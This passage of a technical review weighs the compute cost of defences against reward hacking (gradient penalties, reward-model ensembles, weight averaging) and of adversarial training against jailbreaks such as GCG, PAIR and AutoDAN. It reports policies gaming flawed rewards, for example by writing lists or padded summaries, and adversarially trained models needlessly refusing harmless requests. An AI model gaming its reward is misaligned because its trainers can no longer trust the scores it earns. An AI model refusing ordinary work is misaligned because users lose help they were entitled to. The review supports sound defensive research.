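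These mathematics comparisons may somewhat overstate the gradient penalty's advantage. Ackermann and colleagues did not tune the strength of either penalty on these tasks, and the drop to 44.2 percent suggests that their KL penalty was too strong for the smaller policy. A weaker KL penalty might have narrowed the gap. They also left reference resets out of this comparison.

### Time per step and time to a result

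The figure of about 1 percent for the gradient penalty's overhead comes from timings of the MATH experiments on eight processors. Generation took 7.4 seconds, and the penalty increased the update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a factor of 2.5. The operation count implies a factor of two, and the rest may come from saving, shifting and restoring the parameters.

However, the 60 milliseconds looks too short for a full update. The batch had 1,024 responses. If they averaged 300 tokens, updating a model with 1.5 billion parameters would take about 2.8 × 10¹⁵ operations. Eight of these processors would need about a third of a second even at their theoretical top speed. The software processed each batch in slices, so the published time may cover only one slice. With 16 slices, the full update would take 0.96 seconds and the penalty would add 1.44 seconds, an overhead of about 17 percent, the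 same as for a doubled update in the run that Iso and colleagues timed.

*Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) also supports a low estimate of the overhead. It used a closely related method that also computes a second gradient at shifted parameters. With a 3-billion-parameter model, a step with the extra gradient took 90.56 seconds and an ordinary step took 90.17, a difference of 0.43 percent. Full training runs with a smaller model used the extra gradient only once every five or ten steps. Those runs took 17.00 and 16.87 hours, compared with 16.91 hours for ordinary training, so the overhead was too small to distinguish from normal variation.

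A developer who already uses the KL penalty can replace it with the gradient penalty, so the added overhead is only the difference between the two. Based on timings from Iso and colleagues, the switch would lengthen each training step by less than 7 percent.

Ackermann and colleagues also measured how long each method took to reach the point where they stopped training the 1.5-billion-parameter policy on AlpacaFarm. They repeated the whole process, including reward model training, three times.

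| Method | Repetition 1 | Repetition 2 | Repetition 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 29.9 min, 25.1% | 41.1 min, 27.6% | 19.8 min, 38.5% |
| Reference resets | 32.9 min, 22.3% | 35.4 min, 27.1% | 14.8 min, 42.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 22.1 min, 28.3% | 8.5 min, 29.2% | 17.3 min, 40.2% |

The gradient penalty was faster than the KL penalty and reached a higher win rate in all three repetitions, taking 16 minutes on average instead of 30. Reference resets were better on both measures in the third repetition, which had the most accurate reward model and therefore less for the policy to exploit. Win rates varied far more between repetitions than between methods, so a better reward model seems to have helped more than any of the three regularizers.

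Part of the gradient penalty's speed came from larger updates. Its learning rate (the size of each update) was 5 × 10⁻⁶, while the other methods used 3 × 10⁻⁶. The researchers tried the higher rate for every method and kept whichever rate worked best for each, so this may be a real advantage of the gradient penalty rather than an unfair comparison. Each method also stopped at a different win rate, so the table doesn't directly measure the compute needed to reach a given win rate. But wherever the gradient penalty finished sooner with a better result, it must have reached the other method's win rate sooner.

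The gradient penalty can also save compute by allowing a smaller judge. On GSM8K, training with the penalty and a 1.5-billion-parameter judge took 84 minutes. Training without the penalty took 88 minutes and needed a 4-billion-parameter judge to reach the same accuracy.

### Reference resets as an indirect substitute

NVIDIA researchers used reference resets to keep the KL penalty from overwhelming the reward in long runs. Ackermann and colleagues argue that resets also regularize the gradient implicitly. Once the reward stops rising, ordinary training tends to drift toward flatter regions, and each reset lets the policy continue from the one it has reached.

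A weaker KL penalty doesn't seem to fully explain why resets help, though it is a simpler explanation than flatness. For a fixed reference, the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(R(x, y)/β). Each reset multiplies in another factor of exp(R/β), so *k* rounds ideally give the same policy as a single run with strength β/*k*. But when Ackermann and colleagues tried weaker penalties on the Reddit task, none matched the resets. Gradually lowering the strength during training helped, but still fell short. The route training takes evidently matters, though this doesn't prove that flatness is the reason.

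On that task, resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter model from 62.2 to 78.1 percent, above the 68.5 percent of a model almost three times as large trained with an ordinary KL penalty. The improvement was also large in two of the other three models, but the fourth fell from 82.5 to 82.0 percent.

A reset requires only copying the parameters, and each step between resets takes as long as it would with any KL penalty. Resets add compute because the gradient shrinks only after the reward has levelled off, so training has to continue for more steps. The researchers usually reset every 200 steps. Resetting every 400 steps gave better results, but they decided it took too much compute. Resets also give the developer less control over how flat the solution becomes, since this depends on both the reset interval and the strength of the KL penalty. With the gradient penalty, the developer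 sets the flatness directly through γ.

### The same overhead in supervised training

Researchers looked for flat solutions in supervised learning long before they tried it against reward hacking. Their best-known method, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), trains a model to keep its loss low under the worst small change to its parameters:

min_θ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ρ} L(θ + δ)

This resembles the formula for adversarial training, except that the change δ applies to the parameters instead of the input, and ρ limits its size. SAM estimates the worst change by moving a distance ρ along the gradient of the loss. It then computes a second gradient there and uses it to update the original parameters. Karakida and colleagues showed that this update is a special case of the finite-difference penalty in which γ equals ε, so the ordinary gradient cancels out and only the second one remains.

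Supervised training has no generation stage to hide the second gradient, so SAM takes about twice as much compute as ordinary training. *Sharpness-Aware Training for Free* (2022) describes this as the method's main limitation. Researchers have spent years trying to reduce it:

- *Efficient Sharpness-aware Minimization for Improved Training of Neural Networks* (2021) shifts only some of the parameters and uses fewer examples for the second gradient.
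- *Sharpness-Aware Training for Free* replaces the measure of sharpness with one based on the model's own earlier outputs, which adds almost no computation.
- *SAMPa* (2024) computes the two gradients at the same time on different processors. This saves time but not total compute.
- *EMASAM* (2026) shifts the parameters away from a running average of their past values, so it needs only one backward pass per step.

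This effort is good evidence that doubling the compute of a supervised run discourages people. The same savings matter much less in reinforcement learning, where the second gradient adds between 0.5% and 20% to a typical step. Kim and colleagues borrowed the idea of computing it only occasionally, and found that the interval changed the results more than it changed the running time. Computing the extra gradient every five steps instead of every ten helped the policy solve more problems when it had many attempts, but made it less accurate on a single attempt.

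They wanted to keep the policy's answers varied and did not mention safety as a goal. On average across five mathematics benchmarks, the share of problems a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 64.8 to 67.3 percent, while its single-attempt accuracy fell from 15.6 to 15.2 percent. A developer might therefore adopt something close to the gradient penalty to improve capability.

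### Flat but wrong solutions

The gradient penalty cannot help when a flawed reward is flat. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) gives the extreme case of an automatic checker that accepts every response. The reward is then the same everywhere, so its gradient is zero and the penalty has no effect, however many responses are wrong.

Moya and colleagues also prove a more general result, that no method relying on the checker alone can guarantee in every case that it will reduce only errors and not correct responses. The penalty depends only on the policy and the reward. Suppose the checker accepts two kinds of response, one correct and one not. Swapping which kind is correct would leave the rewards, the gradients and the penalty unchanged, so an update that reduces errors in one case would reduce correct responses in the other. The same limit applies to the KL penalty.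 They note that this doesn't contradict the good results on particular tasks, where hacks may happen to be sharp. They propose auditing some of the accepted responses for correctness, which requires reliable labels as well as compute.

Ackermann and colleagues raise the same concern. If the proxy reward has a flat but incorrect maximum, the penalty could steer the policy toward it, and anyone who relied on large gradients as a warning sign would miss the problem. They did not see this happen, but their policies had at most 3 billion parameters and wrote short answers to mathematics problems and general instructions. A more capable policy might find hacks that work across many wordings and situations, and those would be much flatter than a hack that relies on a particular pattern of brackets.

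### Attempts to reproduce the results

There is little independent evidence. *Using Gradient Regularization to Train Qwen-4B*, a blog post by someone who reimplemented the method, reports 65.3 percent accuracy on difficult science questions. The same model scored 64.1 percent after ordinary reinforcement learning and 64.3 percent before any reinforcement learning. Scores varied by one or two points between trials, so these differences mean little. The training used about 60,000 biology, chemistry and physics problems. A language model graded the answers, so reward hacking was possible, but the two training runs had similar reward curves and the post includes no separate test for hacking.

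The project took about a week and a half and $800 of compute. Much of the trouble came from memory limits, a reward that gave most responses the same score, and a mismatch between the generation and training software. The last two left the gradient close to zero, and the mismatch did so in ordinary reinforcement learning too.

Experiments on image generators provide some support for the underlying idea. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) also traces reward hacking to sharp regions of the reward, but smooths the reward itself by varying the reward model's inputs and parameters. This improved results across three generations of Stable Diffusion, but most of the evaluation used other proxy scores, and the human study was small.

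No developer is known to have used the gradient penalty on a large model. The work of Ackermann and colleagues first appeared in February 2026, so its absence from 2025 training reports is no evidence that anyone rejected the penalty over compute. A developer considering it now would have more reason to worry about the lack of tests above 4 billion parameters than about the time each training step takes.

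## Experiments on reward-model ensembles and cheaper substitutes

The gradient penalty steers the policy away from narrow peaks in a flawed reward without changing the reward itself. A reward-model ensemble is meant to flatten those peaks by scoring each response with several models that make different mistakes. Five reward models as large as the policy add 8N operations per token, compared with 6N for the gradient penalty, and since late 2023 researchers have looked for versions that need less compute.

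### Why several models are harder to exploit than one

Reward models trained on the same preference data mostly give similar scores to ordinary responses. Their scores differ more on unusual responses, where each model extrapolates differently, and reinforcement learning produces more of these responses as it goes on. A policy trained against five reward models has to find a kind of response that most of them overrate, rather than one that a single model overrates.

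If each of five models had an independent 10 percent chance of overrating some kind of response, all five would overrate it only once in 100,000 cases. Real errors are correlated. Suppose each model's error has variance s² and any two errors have correlation ρ. The error of the average of *k* models then has variance

s² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

If each reward model's error has variance s², the average of five models with independent errors has an error variance of 0.2s². If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the variance is 0.6s², and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.5s². An ensemble of near-copies therefore adds a lot of compute for little protection.

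### Combining the scores

Coste and colleagues compared three rules for turning the scores R₁ to R_k into one reward:

- Mean: R̄ = (1/k) Σ Rᵢ
- Worst case: minᵢ Rᵢ
- Mean minus spread: R̄ − λ · (1/k) Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)²

The third rule subtracts λ times the variance, so a response loses reward when the models' scores for it differ. Other researchers subtract a multiple of the standard deviation, which has the same units as the scores.

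The table applies the rules to three invented responses, with three reward models and λ = 0.5.

| Response | Scores | Mean | Worst case | Mean minus spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 2.0, 2.2, 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Hack that fools one model | 6.0, 0.5, 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | −0.58 |
| Hack that fools all three | 5.0, 5.2, 4.8 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.99 |

The first hack still scores higher than the good answer under the mean, because one very high score outweighs two low ones. It scores lower under the other two rules. No rule lowers the second hack's score, since there is no disagreement to penalize.

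The worst-case rule may also select a model's score only because a constant lowers all of that model's scores for the prompt. Bradley-Terry training allows such shifts because it depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. *Helping or Herding?* adds a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair, which keeps them centered near zero. The mean doesn't need this correction, because the constants shift the mean score of every response to a prompt by the same amount.

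### Ensembles against a known true reward

Coste and colleagues borrowed a design from Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for human judgment. They used a gold model with 7 billion parameters to label pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters on those labels. Because human annotators often agree only 60 to 75 percent of the time, they also ran a version with a quarter of the labels flipped. They trained the five members of each ensemble on the same data, varying only the order of the examples and the random starting values of the final layer.

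They optimized against these rewards in two ways. Best-of-*n* sampling generates *n* responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the policy's parameters. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, trains the policy, which here had 1.4 billion parameters.

Ensembles of the 44-million-parameter models raised the final gold score under best-of-*n* by about 30 percent over the average single model, and by about 75 percent when labels were flipped. The worst-case and spread rules showed no over-optimization even at 12,500 responses per prompt. The mean over-optimized when labels were flipped, as expected from the example above.

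Over-optimization was harder to prevent with PPO. The worst-case and spread rules reduced it but did not stop it until Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty, with a strength of 0.01. A single reward model needed a strength of 0.2, which lowered the gold score considerably. Even with the weaker penalty, a developer using an ensemble would need to run the reference model's forward pass in addition to the extra reward models.

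The extra reward models added little compute in most of these runs. Four more models of 44 million parameters add about 4 percent to the arithmetic of updating a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, while four more of 1.3 billion parameters add about 124 percent. The larger ensemble helped at least as much as the smaller one. With flipped labels, the spread rule outperformed single reward models of the same size in 58 percent of best-of-*n* comparisons at 44 million parameters and 74 percent at 1.3 billion. With PPO, it did so in about 63 percent at both sizes, though the larger models needed twice as many training steps. Adding a fourth member made a noticeable difference, but a fifth added little.

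### Members that share pretraining share errors

All five members in those experiments started from the same pretrained model. The Google paper *Helping or Herding?* tested how much this matters by pretraining five versions of the T5 language model at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. It then fine-tuned each version five times on human preferences, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

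On ordinary test pairs of Reddit summaries, the 25 reward models of each size had almost the same accuracy, with a standard deviation below one percentage point. But they often disagreed when picking the best of many responses. At 3 billion parameters, two models with the same pretraining chose the same summary out of 16 in 57 percent of cases, and two with different pretraining did so in 40 percent.

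The scores also show how much of a reward model's error a second model can reveal. When a 3-billion-parameter model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its picks 2.88 on average. Models with different pretraining scored the same summaries 2.35, so the first model had apparently overestimated them by 0.53. Models that shared its pretraining scored them 2.63, which reveals less than half of that overestimate. At the two smaller model sizes, they revealed less than a third.

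Pretraining each ensemble member separately takes far more compute than fine-tuning each one separately. For a reward model built on a base the size of DeepSeek R1's, four more pretraining runs would take 11.2 million GPU-hours, about 76 times what R1 used for reinforcement learning. No developer would use that much compute for a reward model alone.

Reinforcement learning even against a separately pretrained ensemble still led to reward hacking, with every member of the ensemble rewarding the changes. About half of an assistant's answers were lists, compared with 8 percent of the answers in the preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. A policy trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be false.

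The researchers describe their conclusions as more negative than those of Coste and colleagues. The difference in data probably explains part of this. Randomly flipped labels don't favor any style, but human annotators slightly preferred longer summaries. Every reward model learned that preference and extended it far beyond the lengths in the data.

### Five small models or one large one

Most papers compare an ensemble with a single model the size of one member. A developer with a fixed amount of compute for scoring could instead use one larger reward model. The appendix of *Helping or Herding?* has enough data to compare an ensemble with a larger model. The ensembles below average their members' scores, and the last column gives the evaluator's score after reinforcement learning with the weakest KL penalty tested.

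| Reward models | Total parameters | Summaries, best of 64: win rate | Assistant, best of 32: win rate | Summaries, reinforcement learning: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 3B | 3B | 85.3% | 77.9% | 1.73 |
| Five of 770M, shared pretraining | 3.9B | 81.4% | 77.6% | 1.56 |
| Five of 770M, separate pretraining | 3.9B | 85.0% | 79.2% | 2.04 |
| Five of 3B, shared pretraining | 15B | 87.3% | 80.5% | 2.36 |
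| Five of 3B, separate pretraining | 15B | 90.0% | 81.6% | 2.37 |

An ensemble of five small reward models with shared pretraining did slightly worse than one large model, despite using more compute. Pretraining the small models separately made the ensemble competitive, and clearly better under reinforcement learning, but separate pretraining is too expensive to do for this purpose. The evaluator was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so it may share some of the tested models' errors. A second judge not trained on those preferences detected more reward hacking.

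So a developer with spare compute may reasonably use it to train a bigger reward model before trying an ensemble. An ensemble makes more sense once the reward model is as large as is practical, but each extra member then takes the most compute.

### Separate adapters on a shared model

The first way to reduce the overhead is to store the large model once and share it across the ensemble. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a parameter matrix W and adds a small trainable correction BA, where B and A are thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 8, LoRA trains about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Each ensemble member has its own set of corrections, called an adapter, and its own output layer.

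Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, calculate that *k* separate models need k(M + L) parameters and an adapter ensemble needs M + kL + kA, where M is the size of the shared model, L of an output layer and A of an adapter. With five members on a 7-billion-parameter model and adapters each 1 percent of its size, memory falls from 70 to about 15 gigabytes. Training needs gradients and optimizer data only for the adapters and output layers. Scoring still takes nearly as much arithmetic as with separate models, because each adapter changes the intermediate results throughout the network and the whole model has to run once per member.

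Zhang and colleagues tested three-member ensembles on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Adapters alone could not turn an instruction-following model into a good reward model, so they first fine-tuned the shared model in full on part of the data. With best-of-*n*, the adapter ensemble did as well as three separate models. With PPO, the researchers could not load the three separate models together during training, and the adapter ensemble did best among the versions they could run.

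Here a resource limit clearly ruled out a method, but the limit was the memory available to a research group. Three frozen models of this size take 42 gigabytes, far less than a large laboratory uses to train one model. The paper's scores on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, are less informative. Adapters scored 4.35 and separate output layers 4.20, with standard errors of about 0.1. The same table gives 4.16 for separate models after PPO, which contradicts the statement that PPO could not be run with them.

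Adapter ensembles lose some of the variety of full ensembles. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that the members of a plain adapter ensemble were too similar for their disagreement to measure uncertainty well. They stacked the members' A matrices into one tall matrix and trained the ensemble to increase its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. Only members that differ add to the matrix's rank, and the nuclear norm is a stand-in for rank that gradient methods can optimize. They then trained the policy with a penalty proportional to the standard deviation of the members' scores, as well as a KL penalty. This method restores some variety among the adapters, but they still share the same pretraining.

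### Several output heads on a shared model

To reduce compute, the reward models in an ensemble can share every layer except the last. The shared layers turn a prompt and response into a list of numbers *z*, and each model's own last layer, called a head, computes a score wᵢ · z. A head for a typical 7-billion-parameter model has 4,096 weights, so four extra heads add almost nothing to memory or scoring time.

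Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, compared an ensemble of three reward heads sharing one 1.3-billion-parameter model with an ensemble of three separate models of that size. Both ensembles used the worst-case rule, which takes the lowest of the three rewards. A quarter of the training labels were wrong, and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model scored the results. PPO reached similar gold scores with either ensemble, and both avoided the decline that occurred with a single reward model.

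The heads also needed only one pass through the preference data, while the separate models needed three each, or nine in total. After one pass each, the separate models failed to prevent over-optimization. Ahmed and colleagues call the savings in memory and time "tremendous" but don't report measurements of either.

Their baseline may have been weaker than necessary. They limited both ensembles to three members because, they said, earlier work had found no benefit from a fourth or fifth. But Coste and colleagues, whom they cited, had found a noticeable gap between three and four. A full ensemble of four or five might have outperformed the heads.

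Because the heads share a model, they do not represent a response independently. Two heads' scores differ by (wᵢ − wⱼ) · *z*. If the shared model gives a hacked response nearly the same *z* as a good one, each head will score the two responses nearly the same, and the heads will disagree no more than usual on the hacked one. Zhang and colleagues expected this to limit heads, and heads did worse than adapters in their PPO runs. Gleave and Irving, in an earlier study that Ahmed and colleagues discuss, found that disagreement between heads on a shared model was only weakly related to the model's errors on summaries.

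### Averaging the parameters

Merging the ensemble into one model adds the least overhead at scoring time. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes several reward models from the same pretrained model and averages each parameter across them. The merged model takes the same memory and scoring time as a single reward model.

Averaging the parameters of two neural networks usually produces a network that performs badly. It works here because models fine-tuned from the same starting point stay close together, and a model built from a weighted average of their parameters is at least as accurate as the same weighted average of their accuracies. When the parameters differ only slightly, the averaged model's score is approximately the average of the members' scores. The members still have to differ to be useful, so Ramé and colleagues varied the order of the data, the learning rate,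 the dropout rate and the checkpoint from which each run started.

WARM saves compute only after training, because it still needs a full fine-tuning run for each member. Developers often make several such runs anyway to find good settings, and the resulting models could serve as members. Averaging checkpoints from a single run would take less compute, but Ramé and colleagues found that it worked less well.

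They also use a simplified two-layer model to explain why averaging parameters might do better than averaging scores. Suppose a fraction *p* of the runs learn to rely on some feature of the text. Averaging the scores gives that feature weight *p*, while averaging the parameters gives it weight *p*², because the feature passes through two layers and averaging scales each by *p*. If one run in three relies on the feature, its weight is 1/3 with averaged scores and 1/9 with averaged parameters.

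Averaging parameters instead of scores changes the outcome for the hack that fools one model of three. The other two models give the hack 0.75 on average, and the fooled model scores it 5.25 higher. Averaging the scores gives 0.75 + 5.25/3 = 2.5, which beats the good answer's 2.0. Averaging the parameters gives 0.75 + 5.25/9 = 1.33, which is below 2.0. But a feature that every run relies on has *p* = 1 and keeps its full weight, however misleading it is. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge this and give summary length as the example.

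The experiments used small PaLM models, with a larger PaLM model providing the preference labels and judging the summaries. A policy trained by reinforcement learning against an average of six reward models produced summaries that won 79.4 percent of comparisons with those from a policy trained on the best single reward model. Averaging ten models delayed the collapse in quality further but did not raise peak quality. An ordinary ensemble of two models did worse than an average of two and began reward hacking early.

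Ramé and colleagues did not compare their six averaged reward models with an ordinary ensemble of six. They stopped at an ensemble of two "for computational reasons", even though they worked at Google DeepMind and the reward models were among the smallest in the PaLM family. Their result therefore shows that averaging is better than using one model or an ensemble of two, but not that it matches the full ensemble it replaces. Google later used averaged reward models to train its open Gemma 3 models.

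WARM produces a single score, so it loses the disagreement signal completely. The developer can't use the worst-case or spread rule, and gets no warning when the policy reaches responses on which the original members would have disagreed. Coste and colleagues found this signal useful with noisy labels. Disagreement grew about 2.5-fold when they trained on the mean, but only about 20 percent when they penalized disagreement. Ramé and colleagues reply that simple averaging often performs about as well as the more elaborate rules, and the results in *Helping or Herding?* support this. Weight averaging also can't combine models with different architectures or pretraining, the differences that give an ordinary ensemble its most useful variety.

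The table compares the options for five members built on a 7-billion-parameter model, stored at two bytes per parameter.

| Method | Memory for scoring | Scoring arithmetic | Reward-model training | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models, separate pretraining | 70 GB | 5× | Five pretraining and five fine-tuning runs | None |
| Separate models, shared pretraining | 70 GB | 5× | Five fine-tuning runs | Errors from pretraining are shared |
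| Adapters | About 15 GB | About 5× | One full run and five light ones | Members are more alike |
| Heads | 14 GB | About 1× | One run | All heads use one representation |
| Averaged parameters | 14 GB | 1× | Five fine-tuning runs | No disagreement signal |

A developer who already uses one reward model can therefore get some of the benefit of an ensemble with no extra time per training step. The compute needed for scoring is still a good explanation for why developers don't use five separate reward models, but it is a weak explanation for why they use a single plain one today.

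### Larger models and newer measures of uncertainty

The largest reward model of published size that these researchers optimized against had 7 billion parameters, and the policies wrote short summaries and chat answers. Within that range, the benefit doesn't shrink as models grow. In *Helping or Herding?*, separate pretraining raised the win rate for summaries by 3.6 percentage points at 220 million parameters, 5.8 at 770 million and 4.7 at 3 billion. Shared pretraining raised it by 1.5, 2.2 and 2.0. These small experiments are probably a fair guide to the random errors of larger reward models. They are a weaker guide to hacks that a much stronger policy might find, or to long tasks in which an AI agent takes many steps before the result is scored.

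More recent work has moved toward getting an uncertainty estimate from one model. *RewardUQ* (2026), from ETH Zurich, compares several common methods, including ensembles of small heads and adapters. The size of the underlying model and its starting point mattered more than the choice of method. Most earlier studies had started from general pretrained models, and *RewardUQ* concludes that they would have done better to start from a model already tuned for scoring responses. Open reward models are free to download, and starting from one adds no compute to each training step.

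*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) estimates uncertainty with either an ensemble or a prompted language model, and uses the estimate in training the policy. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies the idea to best-of-*n*, subtracting from each score an estimate that should be small for typical responses and large for atypical ones. Another alternative is a reward model that routes each response to specialized sub-networks. *UMM-RM* notes that such a model generally takes longer to run, and so merges the sub-networks into one model.

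*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) trains a single reward model to predict a range of plausible scores. It uses conformal prediction, which adjusts the width of the range on held-out examples until the range contains the correct score as often as intended. This coverage guarantee normally holds only for new examples that resemble the held-out ones, and reinforcement learning moves the policy's responses away from them.

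The paper justifies the method by saying that ensembles have "prohibitive computational overhead" in reinforcement learning for large models. It cites Coste and colleagues and *Helping or Herding?* for this, but neither measured such an overhead. Coste and colleagues called fine-tuning several copies of a reward model "relatively inexpensive" compared with pretraining a larger one. The timings from Iso and colleagues imply that four more models add less than 40 percent to the time per step.

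## Experiments on adversarial training of language models

Papers on adversarial training also call its compute overhead prohibitive, and the claim is better supported here. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole approach as computationally prohibitive at the scale of modern language models.

The expense comes from the inner half of the min-max objective, the search for the most damaging change δ before each update. At 4N operations per token for each attack step, K steps multiply the compute of an ordinary update by 1 + 2K/3, which gives 7.7 for ten steps but only 1.7 for one. (Simulated attacks on the parameters have the same structure, with a larger inner step.)

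### The image classifiers

Researchers developed the standard methods on image classifiers, where the inner search is fairly easy. A pixel can become slightly brighter or darker, so the attack can follow the gradient of the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual multi-step attack, takes several small steps along the gradient and after each one pulls the image back to within a fixed distance of the original.

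Researchers then tried to cut the number of passes. "Free" adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses one backward pass to compute the gradients for both the parameters and the image. It updates both at once and repeats each batch several times so that the attack can build up. It goes through the data fewer times to offset the repeats.

In *Fast Is Better than Free* (2020), Wong, Rice and Kolter trained against an attack that took a single large step from a random starting point. This worked about as well as the multi-step attack in many settings, but they also described a failure now called catastrophic overfitting. Within about one pass through the data, a classifier's accuracy against multi-step attacks could drop to nearly zero. Its accuracy against the single-step attack stayed high, so the failure didn't show in the training curves.

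A single-step attack assumes that the loss rises in a straight line from the original image to the edge of the allowed region. Training can instead make the loss curve, so that the point at the edge is harmless while points closer to the original still fool the classifier. The attack then misses the worst case, and training on the examples it produces is no longer useful. Wong and colleagues' remedy was to run a multi-step attack on a small batch now and then, and to stop training when accuracy fell. This check takes very little compute, but developers have to think to include it.

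### Searching over tokens

Tokens are discrete, so an attacker can't change text slightly in the way they can make a pixel slightly brighter. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ ways to append 20 tokens to a prompt, and the gradient only roughly predicts the effect of replacing one token with another.

The usual search method is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). It starts from arbitrary tokens and uses the gradient to list promising single-token swaps. It then runs the model on a sample of these swaps, often 512, and keeps the best one. These runs account for almost all of the compute. At that sample size, a 500-step attack takes more than 250,000 forward passes. According to *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defenses, one attack on a 7-billion-parameter model takes 20 minutes on an A100 processor.

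*HarmBench* also introduced R2D2, an adversarial training method that borrows from "free" training to reduce the compute needed to train against GCG. R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 stored attacks. For each update, it draws eight of them, improves each with five GCG steps against the current model, and trains on the results. Every 50 updates, it replaces a fifth of the pool with new attacks. The training lowers the probability of the harmful reply, raises the probability of a fixed refusal, and includes ordinary chat data to keep the model useful.

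The run took 500 updates and 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. Building eight new attacks from scratch for every update would have taken more than 1,300 GPU-hours, not counting the training itself. GCG succeeded against the resulting model 5.9 percent of the time, compared with 31.8 percent against Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat. The protection was weaker against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request.

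### Attacking the embeddings

A language model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, before doing anything else with it. Xhonneux and colleagues moved the attack there. They add a small change δ to each embedding and improve it for ten steps:

δ ← δ + α · sign(∇ log f(ŷ | x + δ))

Here ŷ is the harmful reply the attack is meant to produce and α is the step size. No user could type the result, since the altered embeddings don't correspond to any tokens. The method relies on the assumption that a model trained to resist these attacks will also resist attacks made of real text.

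Their CAT algorithm minimizes

E[−log f(y | x + δ) + log f(ŷ | x + δ)] + E[−log f(y′ | x′)]

where y is a refusal and the last term is ordinary training on harmless chats (x′, y′). A second algorithm, CAPO, needs no chat data. It compares the model with a frozen copy f₀ of the original through

h = log[f(y | x + δ) / f₀(y | x)] − log[f(ŷ | x + δ) / f₀(ŷ | x)]

and minimizes (h − 1/(2β))². With their setting of β = 0.25 the target for h is 2, so training stops pushing once the refusal has become about 7.4 times as likely relative to the harmful reply as it was in the original. A loss without such a target could keep rising until the model refused everything.

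| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward / backward passes per attack | 2,565 / 5 | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
| Attacked examples per batch | 32 of 256 | 8 of 64 | 64 of 64 |
| Updates | 2,000 | 780 | 360 |
| Total passes | 165,632,000 | 234,000 | 552,960 |
| Seconds per update (one A100) | 1,567.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The factor of 299 that Xhonneux and colleagues highlight is R2D2's total number of passes divided by CAPO's. The same ratio for CAT is 708. CAPO takes more passes than CAT because it attacks every example in the batch. A CAPO update needs about five times as many passes as a CAT update, so it is odd that their timings are identical.

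Both factors are probably too high, because they are based on 2,000 updates for R2D2, whereas *HarmBench* reports 500. At 1,567.8 seconds each, 2,000 updates would take about 870 GPU-hours, nearly seven times the run's actual total. With 500 updates, the factors fall to 177 for CAT and 75 for CAPO, which is still a very large saving. At 3.2 seconds per update, CAT finishes in about 42 minutes on one processor.

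CAT's attack only roughly doubles the compute needed for fine-tuning. Because only an eighth of each batch consists of harmful requests, the attack adds 80 forward and backward passes per update to the roughly 70 used for the training itself. By the same count, R2D2's attack multiplies the compute for fine-tuning by about 95.

### Robustness and needless refusals

Xhonneux and colleagues attacked each model with GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, which generates readable jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm. They also gave each model 40 harmless requests, such as "Tell me a story", worded like the harmful ones, and counted how many it answered. MT-Bench scores conversation quality out of 10.

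| Model | GCG success | AutoDAN success | PAIR success | Harmless questions answered | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 100% | 7.28 |
| with R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 42.5% | 5.74 |
| with CAT | 5% | 0% | 10% | 99% | 5.51 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% | 6.74 |
| with CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 100% | 5.81 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 97.5% | 8.14 |
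| with CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 65% | 7.39 |
| with CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% | 7.53 |

On Zephyr, CAT did better overall than R2D2, though it needs less compute. (The paper's table labels the CAT row CAPO, but the text and settings identify it as CAT. The text also gives PAIR's success rate against R2D2 as 40 percent, while the table gives 60.) The R2D2 model's refusals depended on phrasing. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered the same request when it began with "Could you please".

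Adversarial training on embeddings made every model more robust to GCG and AutoDAN. The results against PAIR were mixed, since CAT hardly helped Mistral and didn't help Phi-3 at all. Each attack figure is based on 40 prompts, so a five-point gap is a difference of two prompts.

CAT also causes more needless refusals than the Zephyr row shows. When Xhonneux and colleagues asked the models 5,700 multiple-choice questions in chat format, the original Zephyr refused none, the CAT version refused 217, and R2D2 refused 308. Phi-3 with CAT answered only 65 percent of the harmless questions.

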